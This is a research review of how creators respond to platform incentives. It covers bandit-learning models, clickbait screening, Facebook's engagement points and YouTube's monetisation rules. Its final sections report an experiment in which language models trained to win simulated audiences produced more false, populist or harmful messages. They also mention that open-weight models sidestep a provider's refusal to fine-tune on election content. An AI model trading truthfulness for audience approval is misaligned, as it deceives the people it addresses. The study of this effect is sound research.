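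One standard algorithm, Hedge, recommends a creator with a probability proportional to e raised to the power ρ × (total past quality). It also spreads a small share of recommendations, ε, evenly among all creators. The learning rate ρ determines how strongly past quality affects the next choice. A common schedule lowers ρ as 1/√n, where n is the round. This keeps regret low when the options don't respond to the algorithm.

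Creators do respond. If there are N rounds in total, Theorem 1 limits quality in round n of any equilibrium to

q ≤ [ρₙ₊₁ (1 − ε) δ(1 − δᴺ⁻ⁿ)/(1 − δ)]^(1/(c − 1))

The proof compares a creator's plan with the same plan minus the work in round n. Skipping that work saves qᶜ but lowers the chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most ρₙ₊₁(1 − ε)q. The rest of the expression sums the discounted losses over those rounds. If the saving is larger than the total loss, the creator skips the work.

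The limit is about 8.1/√(n + 1) with quadratic cost (c = 2), δ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 1/√n and a long horizon. Hu and colleagues prove a similar limit for EXP3, the bandit version of Hedge, which learns only from the content it recommended. The EXP3 column assumes two creators.

| Round | Highest possible quality under Hedge | Highest possible quality under EXP3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 7.0 |
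| 10,000 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.70 |

All future recommendations are worth at most 9 in this example, so no creator would choose a quality above 3. The EXP3 limit therefore rules out no further choices at round 100 and few at round 10,000. The Hedge limit is much more informative, though actual effort can be well below it. For two creators with equal records, more effort is worthwhile only up to about an eighth of the limit.

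Hu and colleagues don't expect real platforms to use these exact algorithms, and a creator who posts daily would need 27 years to reach round 10,000. More generally, the longer a creator's record, the less each new video counts. A platform can keep the learning rate from falling to zero by giving more weight to recent videos. But Hu and colleagues show that simply raising the rate can leave the game without an equilibrium in which all creators make the same fixed choice.

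### When ordinary algorithms reward effort

Standard algorithms can also lead creators to do their best work. Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023), in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, model an online labour market in which a worker chooses the quality of a piece of work after getting the job. They show that two common bandit algorithms, UCB and ε-greedy, have an equilibrium in which the best workers essentially always perform at their highest level.

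Two differences from Hu and colleagues' model help explain this. Here, workers put in effort only when they have a job, and the effort of improving their work never outweighs the value of the job. They also value later rewards as much as immediate ones. Video creators are in a worse position on both counts, because they have to make a video before they know whether anyone will see it, and many need the income soon.

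The result also requires that at least two workers can reach the highest level and that everyone knows what that level is. If nobody knows it, the platform must first run an auction-like stage. Workers can't see whom else the platform chooses, which makes it hard for them to agree to do less. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), participants keep part of the value they produce. Any algorithm with low regret against arbitrary sequences of results can then have an approximate equilibrium in which the platform's average share falls toward zero. Esmaeili and colleagues attribute this to tacit collusion. Such collusion may be easier on a public feed, where creators can see which posts do well.

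### Removing creators who fall below a standard

Hu and colleagues get around slow learning by adding a punishment. In their first algorithm, the platform permanently stops recommending any creator whose quality falls below a threshold and continues to use Hedge among the rest.

Suppose P creators share the recommendations equally. Cutting effort to zero for one round saves a creator qᶜ but costs them all future recommendations. Staying is worthwhile as long as qᶜ is at most δ/P, so the platform sets the threshold just below

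q = (δ/P)^(1/c)

If there are enough rounds, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which every creator exactly meets the threshold in every round except the last. With quadratic cost and δ = 0.9, quality stays at about 0.67 with two creators and 0.30 with ten. If the threshold is any higher, creators prefer to save the effort and accept removal.

When viewers have different tastes, the platform also has to decide what kind of content to require. Hu and colleagues represent content as an arrow, with length for quality and direction for subject or style. A viewer enjoys content more if its arrow is longer or points closer to their taste. Requiring all creators to aim at the average taste gives the same quality as before but serves viewers with unusual tastes poorly.

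The second algorithm sets a separate standard for each creator. It assigns each viewer to the creator whose standard suits them best, and removes any creator whose content would give some type of viewer less enjoyment than the standard requires. The platform chooses the standards that maximize viewers' enjoyment while keeping each creator's effort at or below δ times their share of the viewers. Enjoyment then comes arbitrarily close to this maximum, or exceeds it, in every round except the last.

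With this algorithm, enjoyment does not have to fall as the number of creators grows. If all viewers have the same taste, the platform can assign them all to one creator, who will supply a quality of about 0.95 to avoid being removed and losing the whole audience.

Whether specialists are better depends on how different tastes are and how quickly the cost of producing quality rises. Suppose viewers are evenly split between two tastes. If cost rises with the square of quality, two specialists never do better than one creator who aims between the tastes. If it rises with the fourth power, specialists do better once the angle between the tastes exceeds about 66 degrees. In the limit where quality below 1 costs almost nothing, the second algorithm does as well for viewers as any algorithm can, if there are at least as many creators as types of viewer.

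These guarantees assume that the platform sees everyone's content accurately after each round, including content it didn't recommend. Hu and colleagues leave both the bandit version and noisy feedback to future work. Noise could make permanent removal very harsh on honest creators. If the platform misjudged each honest creator's good content in 1% of rounds, it would remove half of them within 69 rounds.

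### Screening out clickbait

*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) studies the opposite case, in which creators can game the ranking but can't improve their content. Each item has a fixed average value, v, once clicked. Its creator chooses its click rate, s, through the title and thumbnail, and wants as many clicks as possible. The platform doesn't know v or s at first. It observes whether viewers click, and learns something about v only when they do.

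The platform wants clicks, but not clicks that promise much more than the item delivers. In the main example, its payoff from a recommendation is

sv − 5(s − v)²

which is highest when s = 1.1v. An item worth 0.8 should therefore have a click rate of 0.88, which gives the platform 0.672. If the creator raises the click rate to 1, the platform gets 0.60.

This problem remains even when the platform knows everything about the items. If the platform always recommends the item with the highest v, that item's creator can't lose the recommendation, so the creator's best response is a click rate of 1. Recommending whichever item gives the platform the highest payoff works only slightly better. If the best item is worth 0.8 and the next 0.78, the first creator can raise the click rate to about 0.96 before the platform prefers the second item. If the next item is worth 0.7 or less, the first creator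 can again raise the click rate to 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose UCB-S, an algorithm that adds screening to UCB. It uses the data so far to keep a range of plausible click rates and a range of plausible values for each item, and it recommends the item with the highest plausible value. If no plausible click rate would be right for any plausible value, the algorithm removes the item. It stops recommending removed items unless it has removed every item, in which case it chooses among them at random.

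The ranges start out wide, which protects honest creators from being removed through bad luck but also lets dishonest ones depart somewhat from the right click rate. Over 50,000 rounds, an item worth 0.75 that gets a click every time would typically be recommended about 3,100 times before it is removed. A creator who expects to be shown more often has to stay closer to the right click rate, because the platform will estimate the item's click rate more accurately.

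In every equilibrium, the best creator's click rate is therefore within roughly √(K log T/T) of what the platform wants, where K is the number of creators and T the number of rounds. Creators of worse items can exaggerate by an amount that grows with how far their item's value falls short of the best. Total regret grows at most in proportion to

√(KT log T)

Quadrupling T roughly doubles this limit, so the limit on the average loss per recommendation roughly halves. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least order √(KT) in some cases, so no algorithm can do much better in general.

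Simulations compared UCB-S with ordinary UCB, using four creators whose items were worth 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675. After every 50,000 rounds, each creator adjusted their click rate in the direction that brought more clicks. Under UCB-S, the best creator moved from a click rate of 1 to close to the desired 0.825 within 20 adjustments. Among the others, creators with worse items exaggerated more. Under ordinary UCB, all four click rates stayed near 1.

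UCB-S did worse than UCB at first because it removed so many exaggerating creators that it often had to choose at random. A platform that switches to UCB-S would therefore get worse results at first, and a short trial could hide the algorithm's later advantage. The simulated creators also learned the consequences of removal by being removed and starting again in the next period, whereas a real creator who permanently loses a channel may not get a chance to apply that lesson.

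### Quality and gaming in the same learning system

Both models use the threat of permanent removal, but to deter different behaviour. Creators in Hu and colleagues' model put in too little effort because the reward comes too late, while those in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model exaggerate because an ordinary algorithm doesn't penalise it. A real creator can do both, and a remedy for one problem may make the other worse.

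Hu and colleagues discuss a 2022 paper by Haghtalab, Lykouris, Nietert and Wei, whose method discourages manipulation by delaying the use of feedback. In Hu and colleagues' model, the same delay would fail to encourage good content. The speed of learning therefore seems to act much like incentive strength, b, in the case of one creator and one signal. Faster learning from a signal that creators can game would probably raise both quality and gaming.

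Removal has a similar weakness if the platform can't observe quality. If the threshold were a minimum click rate, creators would meet it with the least effort possible, often by using a misleading thumbnail. UCB-S comes closer to a solution because it compares clicks with value after the click. If creators could raise that value, UCB-S would recommend more valuable items more often and allow them a higher click rate. But the platform would then need a measure of value that creators can't inflate. They can inflate watch time, for example, by padding their videos.

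No published model yet seems to have competing creators choose both quality and gaming while the platform learns from feedback. The closest work since 2024 omits parts of this problem. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) models an employer who learns from noisy measures of a worker's effort on several tasks, but it doesn't include creators competing for recommendations. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) studies an investor who can't see what an entrepreneur is working on. Its author believes it is the first dynamic version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem.

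Other models cover only one kind of effort, either gaming or improvement. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024), creators misreport the features of their content, and the platform tries to make honest reporting their best choice. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) uses bonuses to elicit truthful reports. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (2026) models people who actually improve in response to a classifier, such as an author who corrects typos in a paper.

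Older work models both productive effort and gaming, but without a platform that learns by trial. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) includes productive effort and wasteful "window dressing", and finds that a rating agency may want to hide some information because this can discourage window dressing more than productive effort. Zhu and colleagues identify the interaction between adaptive creators and evolving recommender systems as an open problem.

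### Newcomers with no record

A learning system has little information about a new creator, which platforms call the cold-start problem. If it rarely recommends newcomers, they have little reason to put effort into a first video. Most first videos are then weak, which gives the platform even less reason to recommend newcomers. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) proposes a guaranteed number of early views, a published pass mark, and a one-time cash bounty for reaching it. The pass mark also determines how much the platform will recommend the creator afterwards, unlike a one-off eligibility test for revenue sharing.

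In the model, a newcomer chooses quality q before launch, where q is the chance that a viewer engages. The platform shows the content m times and gives the creator H further views if enough viewers engage. Let A be the chance of passing and A′ how fast that chance rises with quality. The bounty that leads the creator to choose the quality with the highest total engagement, net of effort, is

(1 − creator's revenue share) × (m + HA + qHA′) / A′

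The guaranteed views should come as early as possible, because creators value views more the sooner they get them. The chance of passing depends on the number of guaranteed views and isn't affected by their timing. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, one view in each of the first ten rounds is worth a total of 6.5 immediate views to the creator, compared with 2.3 for one view in each of the next ten.

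The pass mark should be high enough that some newcomers miss it. If nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails, making a slightly better video hardly changes a creator's odds of passing. Nguyen suggests aiming for a pass rate of 30–70%. Setting the mark so high that fewer than 30% pass can weaken the incentive to make good content, even though it lets fewer weak creators through.

The formula can give a very large bounty, although Nguyen describes it as small. In the paper's illustrations, a newcomer gets 10 views, needs three engagements to pass, and then gets 20 more. The creator keeps half the value of each engagement, and effort costs 30q².

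| Bounty | Quality | Chance of passing | Expected engagements | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 69% | 7.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 81% | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| 46 (from the formula) | 0.56 | 98% | 16.5 | 45 |

One unit of money is the value of one engagement. A bounty of 2 brings in 2.4 more engagements for a payout of 1.6. The bounty from the formula costs almost three times the value of all the engagements, because at that level of quality nearly everyone passes and A′ is tiny. A platform that wants to gain more than it pays out would choose a much smaller bounty or move the pass mark.

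The bigger problem is that Nguyen assumes creators can't manipulate the measured outcomes, and counts work on titles and thumbnails as quality. Suppose engagement means a click, and a misleading thumbnail raises the chance of a click from 20% to 50%. The creator's chance of passing and collecting the bounty then rises from 32% to 95%. Guaranteed views for newcomers could also weaken the threat of removal, since a removed creator may be able to return under a new name.

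Guaranteed views are also limited, because viewers have only so much time. *After One-Click Video* examines what happens when AI tools greatly increase the number of new videos. If the platform keeps its total number of trial views the same, each video gets fewer of them and chance matters more. If it keeps the number of trial views per video the same, viewers spend more of their time on untested content, and a tenfold increase in new videos would raise a 10% share of viewing time to 100%.

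In the paper's toy model, good videos make up 5% of new content at first, and the most successful videos are almost all good. If new content grows tenfold and the added videos are all mediocre, the share of good videos at the top falls to about 12%, even though none of the added videos targets the trial. If new content grows a hundredfold, the share falls to about 0.1%. The exact figures depend on invented parameters, but in every variation that the paper reports, more new content meant fewer good videos at the top. This pressure gives a platform a reason to favour established accounts, which makes investing in a first video even less attractive.

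### Publishers learning to write for AI answer engines

Creators learn from feedback too. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who revise their pages to get cited by AI answer engines. The engine's rule stays fixed, and publishers take turns making any change that raises their payoff, which is their share of the citations minus a penalty for moving away from their original document.

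The main question is whether this process ever settles down. The answer depends on how the engine allocates citations:

- If the document closest to the engine's answer gets all the credit, there may be no stable outcome at all.
- If closer documents get more credit according to a smooth curve (softmax), revisions can go on forever when the curve is steep enough.
- If credit falls in a straight line with distance, revisions always settle, provided that the engine uses every document to write its answer.

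The proof for the straight-line rule relies on a quantity that rises by exactly as much as a publisher gains from each revision. Because that quantity can't rise forever, publishers eventually run out of revisions that gain more than a trivial amount. This guarantee fails if the engine first retrieves a few documents and ignores the rest, as many real systems do. The rule also gives publishers only a weak incentive, since with five publishers, even a perfect document among terrible ones gets at most 40% of the credit.

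Dekel and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each setting, with five publishers whose documents were points in a square. When the engine used every document, revisions always settled under the smooth and straight-line rules but rarely under the winner-takes-all rule. Even so, the winner-takes-all rule usually gave users more relevant answers and citations, although it did worse on answers when the engine relied entirely on publishers' documents. It also made publishers worse off, because they had to change their documents a lot to get any credit.

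An engine of this kind also rewards documents that agree with its own answer, which the publishers help to shape. When the simulated engine relied more on their documents, its citations matched its answer better, but the answer matched the user's question less well. A publisher can therefore gain citations without helping the user. The model doesn't measure accuracy or research separately, so it treats correcting a mistake and copying the engine's wording as equal effort if both move the document equally far.

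## How creators responded when the rules changed

In the models so far, researchers choose a ranking rule and predict what creators will do. On a real platform, the company changes the rule for its own reasons, usually for everyone at once, and outsiders then try to work out what the change caused. A convincing study would measure creators' work before and after the change and compare it with the work of similar creators whose rewards stayed the same. The most famous case, Facebook's, has little before-and-after measurement and few such comparisons.

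### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of the company's product managers from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents to describe how the company scored these "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

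Facebook began giving extra weight to emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" in 2017. According to a Washington Post report quoted by beSpacific, one employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

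A comment could earn a post points whether the reader agreed with the post or hated it. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Even if a tenth of those comments counted as significant, that tenth would have been worth as much as 48,000 likes. Articles about animals and self-care struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

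Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that an unnamed Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on the platform.

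All these people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party whose posts had become more negative would probably rather blame Facebook than itself. Outside data from Poland support only part of their account. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) described an analysis of the main parties, which found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. So the reward does seem to have changed in the way the parties described.

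The parties' behaviour is less clear. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, found that the opposition party Civic Platform had become more negative in 2015, after it lost power and well before the new rule. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The official pages show no general shift towards negativity, but they may not include the worst of it, because much of the parties' online fighting happens elsewhere.

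A security firm counted 43% more insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics over 15 months. But the count begins with the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which would have angered people under any ranking rule.

The share of negative posts may also be a poor measure of gaming. *Negativity vs. Incivility* (Kim, 2026) followed 1,493 partisan American pages over 13 years. Negative posts drew more angry reactions but fewer likes, "love" reactions and shares, and the link between negativity and most kinds of engagement weakened over time. Uncivil posts drew more engagement of several kinds throughout. These are correlations, but they suggest that a party trying to earn ranking points would have gained more from incivility than from negativity. A party can also post negatively about a problem such as unemployment without trying to game the ranking.

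### Fewer ordinary posts

For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected 193 million posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users said they followed. They used the trend before January 2018 to forecast what would have happened without the new rule. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth, while the number of political posts hardly differed from the forecast.

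The Facebook pages that Zaman and colleagues studied seem to have published fewer non-political posts. The researchers conclude instead that Facebook filtered out non-political posts that got little engagement. But their data cover what pages published, not what appeared in people's feeds, and demoting a post doesn't remove it from its page. If politics made up about 18% of posts at first, which is the average for the whole period, the figures imply that pages published about a sixth fewer non-political posts in the first year than forecast.

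That could be because the new rule cut the reward for ordinary posts, so their makers did less. It doesn't show whether the remaining posts got better or worse, since political content can be either quality work or gaming. The causal claim is also fairly weak. The forecast has no comparison group of pages that escaped the change, and Zaman and colleagues warn that other events and later rule changes could have affected the result. This problem is common. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that platforms often introduce such changes gradually and around major events, such as elections or the pandemic.

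### What Facebook's users got

Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. Users also spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in the company's tests, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved, so the change worked by Facebook's own measures of engagement.

The surveys can't show how much of this creators caused. A feed gets angrier if the ranking picks angrier posts from the same supply, or if creators write more of them. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) has the same limitation, though its design is otherwise the best of the Facebook studies because it includes comparison groups. In Italy, the share of people with non-moderate political views rose by about 5 percentage points more among those who used the internet to form political opinions than among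 those who didn't. In the United States it rose by 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media. Both results concern readers' politics, which could have changed even if creators kept writing the same things.

Facebook later reversed parts of the rule. It lowered the weight on angry reactions in steps, reaching zero by October 2020. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that reducing the weight limited the spread of misinformation and low-quality news. In spring 2020 the company also stopped favouring posts about civic issues and health on the basis that they were likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests had found that this change reduced false content.

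Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the second fix to other topics if it meant a large drop in engagement, according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. These tests, too, mostly measured which posts spread. If parties had become more negative to earn the points, they should have become less negative when the points disappeared. The head of social media for Confederation, a Polish far-right party that did well from emotional posts, said a year later that the party had noticed little effect.

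### YouTube's move from clicks to minutes

YouTube at first recommended videos largely by clicks. In 2012 it began to use watch time, and the company says views immediately fell by 20%. Creators can't remake their videos that quickly, so the drop must have come from YouTube recommending different videos. Milli and colleagues describe YouTube's shift from views toward explicit responses, such as likes and dislikes, as an attempt to curb clickbait titles. YouTube added satisfaction surveys to these signals.

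Evidence of how creators responded to watch time comes mainly from interviews. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, an executive at the video network Whistle Sports said the company was trying to generate watch time because YouTube favoured it. An executive at another network said the best length was 10 to 16 minutes. Length alone doesn't show whether a longer video is more thorough or just padded.

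YouTube also allowed more advertisements in longer videos, which gave these creators a second reason to make them. The interviews don't show how much each motive mattered, but the advertising rule is easier to study because it had a sharp cutoff.

### The ten-minute threshold

YouTube allowed one advertising break in videos shorter than ten minutes and any number in videos of ten minutes or more. Many creators didn't know this until November 2015, when YouTube introduced a new tool for placing breaks. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used the change to study around a million videos by several thousand German YouTubers.

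Kerkhof compared creators by the typical length of their videos before November 2015. The study relies on the idea that a cutoff mainly motivates people who are close to it. Someone who already made nine-minute videos could cross the threshold more easily than someone who made three-minute videos. Comparing creators who started making longer videos with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the first group may care more about money in general.

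Creators who gained room for more advertisements became 20 percentage points less likely to make mainstream videos, a drop of about half from the starting level. Kerkhof counts a video as mainstream if it carries one of the most-viewed keywords in its category that month. Creators' closeness to the threshold had no clear effect on their content before November 2015 and a growing effect afterwards, which is good evidence that the advertising rule caused the change. The response came from creators whose channels had at least 1,000 subscribers, probably because the extra money was worth the effort for them.

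Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers annoyed by the advertisements in a popular kind of video can easily find another like it, so a creator who wants to show more advertisements is less likely to lose viewers in a niche. Consistent with this, each channel's comments came from a smaller group of people. An earlier study by Sun and Zhu, which Kerkhof discusses, found the opposite on a Chinese blogging platform, where bloggers moved toward mainstream topics when the platform began to share advertising revenue. The advertisements there weren't intrusive, so bloggers risked little by competing for the biggest audience.

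Moving to a niche is not in itself either quality or gaming. The closest thing to a measure of enjoyment is the share of ratings that were positive, which fell from 91% to about 87%. Viewers may have disliked the videos or only the interruptions, and the ratings don't show which.

Views went up nonetheless, by more than 40% in the simpler estimates. The strictest estimate is about a third smaller and only weakly significant. Kerkhof suggests that YouTube's algorithm may have favoured videos with more breaks, since YouTube takes a share of advertising revenue. Lam found that each additional advertisement placed through YouTube reduced a video's viewership by 14%, which makes it harder to believe that viewers simply wanted more of these videos. If Kerkhof is right about the algorithm, creators gained views as well as advertising revenue from making videos that viewers rated lower.

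Kerkhof didn't measure padding, but a publisher told Digiday, in *YouTube's lowered mid-roll ad requirement may lead to shorter videos from publishers*, that "you can tell when a video is stretched to be eligible" for mid-roll ads. Viewers could see on the timeline that an ad break was coming near the end, guess that only filler would follow, and leave.

In July 2020 YouTube lowered the threshold for mid-roll ads from ten minutes to eight, which is still the figure in YouTube's *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos*. A creator with seven minutes of material then needed one minute of filler instead of three, but one with five minutes, who might not have added five more, now needed only three. Whether total padding fell therefore depends on how many videos were at each length. Comparing ratings before and after the change would not settle the question either, because viewers began to see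 more interruptions at the same time. Social Media Today quotes YouTube's announcement that it would turn on mid-roll breaks in all eligible existing videos, even where the creator had opted out.

### When the pay fell

The clearest measurements of quality effort come from a change that reduced what creators earned. In September 2019 YouTube settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had collected data on children without their parents' consent. In January 2020 YouTube stopped personalising anything on videos made for children, including advertisements, search results and recommendations. Advertisers pay less for advertisements they can't aim at particular people, and some creators who had tried switching off personalised advertising saw advertising prices fall by 60–90%.

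In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) used 1.8 million videos from 5,066 channels to compare American channels for children with other channels before and after the settlement. To measure originality, they searched each video's transcript for passages the channel had used before, as in a compilation of old clips. They also checked whether creators wrote their own captions or relied on YouTube's automatic ones, which contain more mistakes.

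| Measure on children's channels | Change relative to other channels |
|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% |
| Share of content that was original | −11% |
| Share of videos with manual captions | −27% |
| Viewers' ratings | −10% |
| Views | −20% |

Original content fell by about 27%, because creators made fewer videos and put less original material in each. Smaller channels cut their output more than larger ones. Channels that had made videos for both children and adults reduced the share made for children by 36%.

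The one-creator model predicts this result for quality when the reward b falls, and in this study the researchers observed some of the creators' work directly. They did not observe gaming, so the study doesn't show whether misleading titles declined along with quality, as they do in the linear model. Reusing old clips saves effort, and small children may not mind seeing them again.

The study's main weakness, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, is that children's channels lost personalised recommendations and advertising income at the same time, and either loss could have made new work less worthwhile. Ratings may also have been lower because YouTube was worse at matching videos with viewers. The first year after the change was also the first year of the pandemic, and the comparison removes the pandemic's effect only if it was the same for both kinds of channel.

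YouTube also raised the channel size needed for revenue sharing. Johnson and colleagues cite work by Abou El-Komboz and others finding that some creators left and video production fell. This happened even though these creators, unlike the makers of children's videos, could in principle win the money back by growing their channels.

### Rules against mass-produced content

Platforms have since begun to attach conditions to payment. In July 2025, YouTube revised its revenue-sharing guidelines to better identify mass-produced and repetitive videos, and renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content". The same month, Facebook announced that accounts that repeatedly reused other people's videos, photos or text would temporarily lose access to its payment programmes, and that all their posts would reach fewer people. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, which opened in 2024, limited payment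 to original videos longer than a minute. In late 2024, X began basing payouts on engagement from its paying subscribers instead of on advertisements shown among the replies.

Going by the evidence from YouTube, a minimum length is the riskiest of these conditions. A creator with 45 seconds of material has a reason to stretch it to a minute, just as German YouTubers had a reason to reach ten minutes. The rules against copying are better designed, because creators who try to evade them have to put at least some of their effort into making something new. But software can reword a script or alter a clip enough to pass as original, so the benefit depends on what the platform can detect. The number of accounts that lose their income is a poor measure of success, because it doesn't show whether their owners started making better videos or just opened new accounts.

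### Language models trained to win an audience

Experimenters can control the reward completely if the creators are language models. El and Zou, whose results on social media posts were described earlier, also trained the same two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions and campaign statements from candidates' biographies. Each model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who each explained what they thought of both versions and chose one.

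In the first form of training, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict what the audience had said about both versions. El and Zou then tested each trained model against the same model before training on 1,024 new products, candidates or news articles. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content. All the models had instructions to stay truthful.

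These results are from the second form of training. The last column is calculated from El and Zou's figures on the assumption that each additional false message won all its comparisons because it was false, and would have won half of them if it had been honest.

| Model and task | Share of comparisons won | Messages with false claims, before and after | Most that extra false claims could add to wins |
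|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | 0.2 |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 0.8 |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0.7 |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6 |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | none |

False claims increased in five of the six cases. El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Across both models and all these behaviours, harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases. They call this a bargain in which a model gains an audience by giving up alignment, or good behaviour.

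The last column suggests that most of the audience gain did not come from false claims. They could account for at most about a fifth of the gain in Qwen's social media posts, where they rose the most, and almost none of it in Llama's sales pitches. The rest must have come from something the check for false claims doesn't cover. That could be clearer writing, or flattery and exaggeration that stop short of a false statement, so most of the gain can't be classified as either quality or gaming.

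The percentages that El and Zou emphasise also make the increases sound larger than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose by 57% under the first form of training, or about five more pitches. GPT-4o's check for these problems seems reasonably reliable. Human reviewers mostly agreed with it on a sample of 100 messages, though it missed some encouragement of harmful behaviour.

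The result also depends on the audience, which is a more serious reason for caution. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. The models again learned to win, and populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18%. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. Across both models and both forms of training, harmful content rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience.

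In one test, real people said which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's version over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is very close to its success rate with the simulated audience, so the skill does carry over to people, at least for sales. The test didn't cover social media posts, where false claims had risen the most. Participants also only stated a preference, whereas a customer who receives the product can find out that the case isn't silicone. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented facts, which would weaken the effect.

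Each model also learned from choices between its own messages and then faced an opponent that never adapted, so the models did not compete with each other as the players in the earlier games did. The experiment shows what one creator learns from an audience's approval. An equilibrium among many such creators could be better or worse.

### Whether AI makes quality or gaming cheaper

In the models, a new tool matters for its effect on γ, the effort gaming takes relative to quality. A tool that halves the effort for both leaves γ unchanged, while one that writes titles in seconds but doesn't help with research lowers it.

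In El and Zou's experiment, a single training pass over 1,024 examples was enough to make a small model's messages noticeably more persuasive, so persuasion now takes little effort. But the model always worked from a fixed article, biography or product description. It couldn't interview a witness or improve the product, so the experiment doesn't measure how much effort those kinds of quality work take.

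How easy gaming is also depends on what AI companies allow. When El and Zou tried to train a commercial model through OpenAI's service, it rejected the job on election content. They found no comparable barrier to training a model for sales or for social media engagement. Even if companies blocked that too, a creator chasing engagement could use a model with downloadable weights, as the researchers did.

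When income from children's videos fell, the share of videos with manual captions dropped by 3.8 percentage points. For the creators who stopped adding them, automatic captions replaced more accurate manual ones. Automatic captions are an older form of AI, and they are free. Viewers of channels that would never have paid for captions benefited from them, so their overall effect on quality could still be positive.

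Neither result gives a value for γ. To estimate it, researchers would have to time the same creators on both kinds of work, with and without AI, and have viewers judge the content after watching it.
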